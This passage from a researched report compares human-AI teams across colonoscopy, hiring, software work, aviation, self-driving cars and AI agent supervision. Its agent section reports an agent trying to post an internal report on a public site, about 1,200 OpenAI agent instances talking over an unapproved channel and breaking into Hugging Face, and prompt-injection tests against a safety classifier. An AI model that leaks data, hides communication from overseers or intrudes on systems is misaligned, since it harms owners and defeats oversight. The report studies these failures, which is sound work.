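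Other organisations can copy MASAI's design only if they have many similar cases, most of them easy, and a score that reliably identifies the easy ones. They also need duplicated human work that they can remove, which a hospital ward lacks if only one doctor sees each patient.

### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

Trials lasting a few months provide little information about what happens to people's own skills. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Detection software highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination.

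In trials, doctors usually find more growths during colonoscopies when they use AI software. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials. With the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. The difference was smaller for advanced growths, at 12.7% against 11.5%. A three-month trial in routine practice at Zhou's hospital at Stanford found no benefit, and the hospital stopped using the software.

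In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors perform without AI once they are used to working with it. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The study did not test the AI alone, and the AI cannot perform a colonoscopy by itself.

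The researchers initially interpreted this as a loss of skill. Budzyń and his co-author Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop indicated "a genuine change in behavior". One possible mechanism is that doctors wait for the software to highlight something instead of searching. In an earlier eye-tracking study, doctors moved their eyes over less of the screen when the software was on.

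Zhou raises several objections. The study compared different patients before and after AI was introduced, and the two groups differed in the proportion of women and in the use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for unknown ones. It is unclear whether patients were randomly assigned to unaided colonoscopy after AI was introduced. The study also does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per patient fell too, but not significantly.

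The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for AI-assisted colonoscopies, which is lower than the unaided rate before clinics began using the software. If the patients were comparable, the software did not make up for the skill that endoscopists lost by using it. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the apparent skill loss is not real.

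Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the drop but suggest that doctors had shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel surface. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails, for example through regular sessions without it. The Polish study does not show whether doctors improved at anything else, so the shift in attention remains a conjecture.

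In their reply to critics, Budzyń and his co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. They also noted that skill loss might have affected the unaided groups in earlier randomised trials, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

Two other studies have since found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese hospital for three years after it installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Among the 4,712 patients analysed, detection in the rooms without AI held steady. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But doctors who regularly work without the software keep practising their unaided skills, much as van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

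Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies that found a growth, with the Polish results for comparison. The Norwegian study counted any polyp of at least 5 mm, so the two countries can be compared on how the share changed but not on its level.

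| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors, and only while they used it. Their combined rate stayed higher afterwards, but mainly because the doctors with low rates performed few of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Pedersen and colleagues therefore found neither a loss nor a gain in skill.

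The Norwegian results do not rule out the Polish ones. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Several less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which are the easiest to miss and might be the first to be missed if doctors searched less attentively. Skill loss is plausible in theory, but the evidence from colonoscopy is too mixed to say whether using AI for a few months causes it. None of the studies can show what happens to doctors who use AI from the first day of training.

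### Recruiters, product developers and programmers

Experiments in offices can measure effort more easily than those in hospitals. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested whether people try less hard when the machine is better, as economic models by Athey and colleagues predict. He asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 CVs each. Some recruiters worked without AI, and others received recommendations from a more accurate or a less accurate AI.

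Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each CV and more often simply accepted the recommendation. Recruiters with the weaker AI stayed alert and improved during the experiment. Expertise did not prevent the effect, since experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. The experiment had no AI-only group, although each version's accuracy was known.

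This is good evidence that a more accurate tool can produce a less accurate team, but the recruiters were evaluating CVs for a study and would not have to work with the people they selected.

An experiment at Procter & Gamble found large benefits from AI in more open-ended work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe how 776 of the company's professionals spent a day developing new product ideas. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Every pair combined a commercial specialist with a technical one. Human judges rated the proposals.

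| | Improvement in quality over one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 standard deviations |

One person with AI did at least as well as two without it, and finished faster. Without AI, technical specialists tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals, which suggests the chatbot supplied some of the knowledge a colleague from the other department would have brought.

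A company could use these figures to justify either giving everyone AI or replacing pairs with individuals. The averages support replacing pairs, since a second person added almost nothing once AI was available. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top 10%, which may matter more than the average to a company that develops only its best few ideas. The experiment had no machine-alone arm, so it cannot show how much the remaining person added. That comparison is more important now than when the researchers designed the study, because current models are far better than GPT-4.

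*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on large, established projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to reduce the time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had done so by 20%.

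The trial had no machine-alone arm, and its programmers were unusual in knowing their projects so well that an AI assistant could add little. The trial's most lasting result is that the programmers' beliefs about AI differed from the measurements, so a company that had only surveyed them would have wrongly concluded that AI saved a fifth of their time.

The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. METR started a second experiment later that year and published results in February 2026. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for programmers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, although neither estimate was clearly different from zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes the first group's result as essentially unchanged, but it seems to have mistaken the time saving for a slowdown of similar size.

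METR considered its new data "very weak evidence" about how much AI helped. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The experiment therefore probably understates the benefit. Other researchers will face the same problem, because people who depend on a tool are reluctant to join a trial that may take it away.

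Companies' own records avoid that problem but cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the analytics company Faros AI published in May 2026 on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers produced more with AI, but their colleagues' review time, bugs per developer and failures per code change all grew several times faster than output. The extra code might explain the rise in bugs per developer but not the rise in failures per change, which suggests that reviewers let more faults through even though they spent longer on review.

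## Aircraft and cars: what long use shows

Most workplace trials last days or months. Aviation has a far longer record of people supervising machines and rarely having to intervene, because airline pilots have flown with autopilots since before Fitts published his list in 1951. Carmakers later faced the same problem with drivers. Airlines kept trained crews in the cockpit, while some developers of self-driving cars decided to remove the driver.

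### How airlines keep a crew involved

An airliner normally has two pilots. One flies the aircraft or manages the autopilot, while the other monitors the flight path, reads out procedures and checks the first pilot's actions. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France flight 447, describes how the airline organised this work. Pilots learned a few emergency actions by heart and followed written lists for other failures. A cockpit display showed which systems had failed. Crews practised in simulators and took courses in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to divide tasks, communicate and challenge each other. Regulators required airlines to assess these skills every year. Air France also limited two-pilot crews to ten hours on duty unless it added a third pilot so that they could take turns to rest.

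These arrangements rely on the crew to control the aircraft first when automation fails, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. The crew of flight 447 did none of these things. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The computers received inconsistent speeds, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested.

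The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed, and a sustained stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, but neither copilot mentioned it. After the warning began, the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

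The original fault was brief. Two of the three speed measurements were valid again within 41 seconds. When BEA simulated roughly the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs, the simulated aircraft rolled slowly to the left with little change in altitude.

BEA attributes the failed takeover partly to training. The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning, and had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of gap in practice. Simulator sessions also followed familiar scenarios, so they did not prepare crews for the shock of a real failure.

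The alerts made the diagnosis harder. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but instead of displaying a message about this, they listed the consequences in quick succession. The stall warning was also misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers treated their measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid and silenced the warning, even though the aircraft was still stalling. The warning stopped and restarted several times, which BEA thinks confused the captain when he returned.

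The copilots also did not work well as a team. The captain had left without formally naming a deputy. The less experienced copilot was flying, and the other soon took the lead without either saying so. Each concentrated on his own task and told the other little about what he intended. Regulators required no training for two copilots working without a captain.

To learn how crews usually cope, BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which the same family of aircraft lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, but BEA found no sign in the records that any crew had followed the official procedure, and four crews had not recognised the problem. Basic flying skill seems to have protected these flights. BEA wrote that the Air France accident showed "the limits of the current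 safety model". Among other changes, it recommended regular practice in handling high-altitude stalls by hand, and asked regulators to consider an instrument that shows pilots the wing's angle to the airflow.

### Flying with fewer pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied whether airliners could fly with smaller crews. In "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations, there would be only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA gives technical progress and industry needs as reasons for the study.

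The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the research. According to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, its June 2025 report concluded that for the first of these designs, safety equivalent to that of a normal crew "can currently not be demonstrated". AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main difficulties: a lone pilot may become ill, tired or drowsy, and has nobody to check their actions.

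Using present cockpits as their reference, the researchers found too little evidence that smaller crews would be equally safe. They did not prove that smaller crews are dangerous, so the headline "rules out" is too strong. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that EASA needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going further. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that this would include "smart cockpit" systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide an automatic backup.

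Both supporters and opponents of single-pilot flying could cite Air France 447. The second copilot noticed the climb and, though late and imprecise, called for corrections that the BEA considered sufficient in the short term. A lone pilot would not have had that help. But three qualified pilots did not prevent the accident, so adding a person does not guarantee that anyone will recognise a failure.

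### Why partly automated cars need a driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches constantly and intervenes |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
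| 4 | Drives in limited areas or conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The levels differ mainly in who deals with a failure. A Level 2 system may miss a hazard without detecting that anything is wrong, so the driver has to watch the road as well. A Level 3 system should detect when it is reaching its limits, but it then needs the driver to take over. Using the driver as a backup lets manufacturers sell automation before it can handle every situation, but it also gives the driver very little to do until the moment a quick response matters most.

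Google discovered this difficulty in 2012, when it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees for the motorway part of their commute. Its car project, which later became the separate company Waymo, described the trial in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention at all times and knew that a camera was filming them. They found their commutes less tiring, but they soon trusted the car too much. While his car was travelling at 65 mph, one volunteer turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

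Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged but decided to build cars that needed no human intervention, partly because drivers need time to regain control and partly to serve people who cannot drive. It cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a government study in which some took up to 17 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 500 feet in five seconds and more than 1,600 feet in 17. The driver also needs to understand the traffic before making a good decision.

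Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, later described tests filmed in 2013. CleanTechnica's *Google/Waymo Stopped Testing Level 3 Self-Driving Tech After Testers Literally Fell Asleep* (2017) reports that some testers slept, stared at their phones or put on make-up while the cars travelled at up to 56 mph. Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* quotes Krafcik as saying that such drivers had "lost contextual awareness".

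These tests were informal. The company's account omits how many volunteers took part and how often they looked away, and it includes no comparison of ways to keep them alert. Google also had a commercial reason to favour driverless cars, which it could offer to far more people. Its evidence is still striking because the volunteers had been warned and were on camera, which gave them more reason to stay alert than an ordinary buyer would have.

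### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
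|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop in time by braking as hard as possible |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent but delays braking for a second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
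| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. An alarm at first detection would probably not have been enough for an operator who had stopped watching, because stopping in time required braking within about 3.5 seconds and the drivers in the Virginia Tech study needed at least five to regain control.

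The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which had been streaming a video throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had designed its system to rely on the operator in emergencies. The software delayed emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar could interfere with the test equipment. Volvo's simulations suggested that Volvo's braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

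In the standard Volvo system, a person drives and a machine monitors for emergencies. This works better than the reverse because driving keeps the person active and boredom does not affect the machine's monitoring. Uber reversed these roles and removed the machine that could have acted as a backup.

The operator was experienced. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included practice with dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians. Test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It rarely checked the cameras that recorded its operators, although it had caught 18 of them using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB also notes that people are worse at detecting failures when automation rarely fails.

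After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, reactivated Volvo's emergency braking and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said the second operator and the cameras began to address the problem. Human supervision of automated cars may therefore be workable in testing, but it requires two trained employees per car.

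### Crash records and their limits

The NTSB has also investigated crashes involving Level 2 systems sold to ordinary drivers. It named inattention and over-reliance among the causes of crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. According to Just Auto, the NTSB found that the design of Tesla's system let drivers disengage from driving for long periods.

The overall record of driver assistance is harder to judge. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has collected reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems since 2021, but the reports don't include how far people drive in total with the systems on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, said in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. There is much better evidence that automatic emergency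 braking prevents them.

Driverless services publish more useful figures. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives as 271 million miles. An 82% reduction would imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent IIHS study also favoured Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

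These differences are large, and an independent group found a difference in the same direction as the company did. But their exact size depends on what researchers count and where the cars drive. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception in the IIHS results. Raw crash counts are even less informative. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, while the rate per mile fell.

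Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses data from the state regulator to show that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. These empty miles make driverless cars look somewhat safer in injuries per mile even if they drive no better, because a car with a human driver always has at least one person inside who could be injured. Loupia reports that Waymo's advantage is larger for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car, so empty miles cannot explain the whole difference.

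Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, we would expect only three or four deaths in 271 million miles, so one or two deaths more or fewer would greatly change the result.

The published comparisons also measure driverless cars against existing human drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or driving old cars, and not against an attentive person in a new car with good emergency braking. They are strong evidence that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars reduces crashes, but they cannot show that driverless cars outperform the best human-machine teams.

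### The people behind driverless cars

Driverless services still employ people to help cars from a distance. In early 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published letters in which companies described this work. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to the next available remote assistant. Assistants do not watch particular cars. They may check whether a passenger has left, identify an object or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice. A specialised team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing.

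This resembles deferral, except that the car passes on a question instead of the whole task. A quick response matters much less than in a handover. Waymo says that an answer takes seconds and that the car handles all collision avoidance itself. It has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

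Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Each week, its cars provided 400,000 paid trips and drove over four million miles. That is about 34 trips and 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty, far more than a taxi driver could complete in an hour.

The ratio does not show how often the cars need help, which could be frequent even with so few assistants. If an answer took 30 seconds, 70 fully occupied assistants could provide one for every three miles that the fleet drove. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo says that its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers, and that the raw number of requests is therefore a poor measure of performance. The most informative figure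 would be how often an answer changed what the car did, but Waymo treats that as confidential too.

Remote assistants can also introduce errors. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then asked an assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car acted on that answer and illegally passed the bus. There was no collision. The incident is described in the NTSB's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

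Markey's report uses this case to question the companies' assurances that cars will ignore dangerous advice. It also objects to Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce and need only a local driving licence. But the assistant in the school bus case was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented the error. No federal standards govern remote assistance, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports Markey's call for regulation.

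### Why the two industries chose differently

A pilot usually has longer to respond than a driver. Even on Air France 447, the crew had most of a minute before the aircraft left its safe limits, while an attentive Uber operator would have had two to four seconds. Waymo's design avoids urgent handovers by giving people questions that can wait. This is possible because a car can usually pull over and stop, whereas an airliner has to keep flying until a pilot or an automatic system lands it.

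Pilots also get training that would be impractical for ordinary drivers. They qualify on a particular type of aircraft and return regularly to the simulator, whereas a car buyer may learn about an assistance system from its manual. Both accidents show that training alone is not enough, but it gives airlines a way to correct weaknesses that investigators find.

The economic case for full automation is much stronger for taxis than for airliners, even if the technical difficulties are equal. Air France 447 carried three pilots for 216 passengers, so each pilot's pay was spread over 72 fares, while a taxi driver's pay has to come from one fare at a time. Removing the driver therefore saves a taxi company far more per passenger than removing a pilot saves an airline. The airline also risks more by removing a pilot, because a single accident can kill hundreds of people.

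Responsibility is also easier to share in a cockpit. Two pilots check each other, and the airline and its regulator are responsible for their training and hours. The driver of a partly automated car usually supervises it alone, with no employer to enforce breaks or check attention. Uber, as an employer, could have done both but did little of either. In a driverless car, the passenger does not supervise, and the operating company has to manage the software and the remote staff.

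Accident reports are good evidence of how these arrangements fail but poor evidence of how often, because investigators rarely examine a flight on which the crew took over smoothly or a drive on which an attentive person braked in time. BEA's 13 comparison cases partly correct for this, although it could study only events with sufficient records. Reports also cannot establish what would have happened under another design. NTSB used the road layout and braking tests to calculate how long an attentive operator would have had to respond. Researchers would have to observe many trips, including uneventful ones, to find out how many operators would still be attentive after 19 minutes in a car that drives itself.

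## How companies divide work between staff and AI agents

AI agents use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. A pilot or driver supervises one vehicle at a time, but an employee may supervise several agents at once while doing other work. Each agent can take hundreds of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, so companies have to decide which ones need a person's attention.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

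Companies supervise agents in four main ways, often in combination. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Design | What the person sees | Time it takes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | One command or file change | Seconds, up to hundreds of times a day | The person approves without reading |
| Approval of risky actions only | The few actions that a filter stops | Seconds or minutes, now and then | The filter passes a dangerous action |
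| Review of finished work | A complete document or code change | Minutes or hours | There is more output than anyone can read |
| Monitoring with the power to stop | A running log, or an alert | Constant watching or brief checks | Nobody recognises the problem in time |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long used the first design by default. It asked for approval before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A programmer who wanted a bug fixed might have to approve a file search, a one-line change and a test run. Each request shows a single step, which may not be enough to judge whether that step is safe. For example, a request to delete a folder may not show whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a customer's records.

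A company can reduce the number of approval requests by letting users list commands that never need approval, or by having software identify risky actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made the software check, called auto mode, the default for individual and team subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier examines each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user must approve actions by hand again. In this form of deferral, no person sees a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly passes.

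In the third design, the person waits for the result. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has agents work overnight and return code for its engineers to review in the morning. The engineers see the whole change in context, but the finished code may not show everything the agent did to produce it. At Anthropic, an agent once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but without that block, someone who reviewed only the finished report would have learned of the leak too late.

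Monitoring is also weak if the people doing it don't understand what they are watching. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) describes how about 1,200 instances of an OpenAI system found an unapproved way to communicate in July 2026. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's security team took three days to realise that its own agents were responsible. One person reading a message every ten seconds would have needed more than 190 hours to read them all, so the power to stop agents is of little use at this scale without automatic alerts.

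### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are safe. A plan is easier to judge than an isolated command. It also gives users more to disagree with, such as the choice of design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

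Many users had stopped approving each action well before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A company that called its programmers' work human-in-the-loop because of the default setting would have been wrong about many of those sessions.

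Anthropic also tested how well people review requests. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
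| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If either the person or auto mode could veto a command, the pair would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. This is technically synergy, but the person would have to read every request to add about half a percentage point. A full comparison would also count the safe commands that each side blocked, but the experiment's reported results do not include these.

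The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this fall could reflect differences between long and short sessions. Regular users reach 50 requests easily. In a separate study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that people spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers are with their own code. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if it runs for longer without interruption. Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder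 to interpret, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Outside firms also tested the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it on synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack agents in auto mode by hiding malicious instructions in the material they read, and never succeeded. That result shows little about what auto mode adds, because the newest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of similar attacks even with the permission checks off.

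Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice makes sense only if an engineer reviewing a few important changes to a familiar system does much better than the testers did. That is plausible, but even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands.

Experienced users seem to move towards this kind of selective attention on their own. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how people supervised Claude Code when it still asked for approval by default. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work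 by the agent, with a median length of 45 seconds.) They had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. However, an interruption may only add a forgotten detail, so the higher rate doesn't show that they prevented more harm.

### Amazon's case against repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued against approval requests in general in a June 2026 interview with The Register. The article, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, explains his idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes his example of hospital staff who respond to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false ones. Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions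 start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

Brandwine supported this with analogies and experience, not measurements. Two months later, Anthropic's experiment provided measurements, which fit his account of decline better than his account of a good start. Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells services for running agents and human checkpoints slow agents down. Anthropic has the same interest. Bainbridge did not when she made a similar point about plant operators in 1983, which is a reason to take the argument seriously despite the companies' interest in it.

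According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, the company instead gives every agent its own identity, so the logs show which agent acted and on whose behalf. The person who deployed an agent is responsible for any damage it causes. Amazon also prohibits certain destructive actions, sets a maximum level of access for each agent, and narrows that access further for each task.

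The limits work even when nobody is watching, which is their main advantage over approval. They are incomplete, because an agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to do it. Brandwine said that agents behave much better when they are also given the reason for a prohibition. Making one employee responsible for an agent encourages them to set it up carefully, but doesn't help them notice a fault in time to stop it. IBM has criticised the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement as "liability laundering", and Amazon's arrangement could deserve the same description if the responsible employee can't realistically control the agent.

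The normalisation of deviance is also a risk for companies that remove people. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, warned in a post that organisations come to skip human oversight because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. A company that has run agents for six months without an accident may be safe, or it may only have been lucky so far, like the hospital staff who have stopped answering alarms.

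### When agents produce more than people can read

Replacing approvals with a review of finished work reduces interruptions but not necessarily the amount to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

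Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents in the same study spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person, and that the share of employees' sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Without that waiting, a session would take a fifth of the time, which gives companies a strong incentive to remove approvals. But this figure overstates the gain, because an idle agent costs little and the employee may have been directing another agent in the meantime. Some of the waiting was also presumably for new instructions, which agents would need even if the company abolished review.

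Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the agents and encourages staff to use them for almost everything. Other companies are more likely to face the problem with particular kinds of work. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) quotes Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, as saying that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it. If so, a reviewer with two hours should spend them on a few difficult pieces of work rather than divide them equally among everything the agents produce.

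### How much people delegate

The best public data on delegation come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations into five types, and counts two as automation and three as augmentation. The two automation types are directive conversations and feedback loops. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and adds little else. In a feedback loop, the user asks for something, such as an edit to an email, and then asks for changes, such as a more casual version. In the three augmentation types, the user develops a piece of work together with Claude, asks Claude to check something, or uses Claude to learn.

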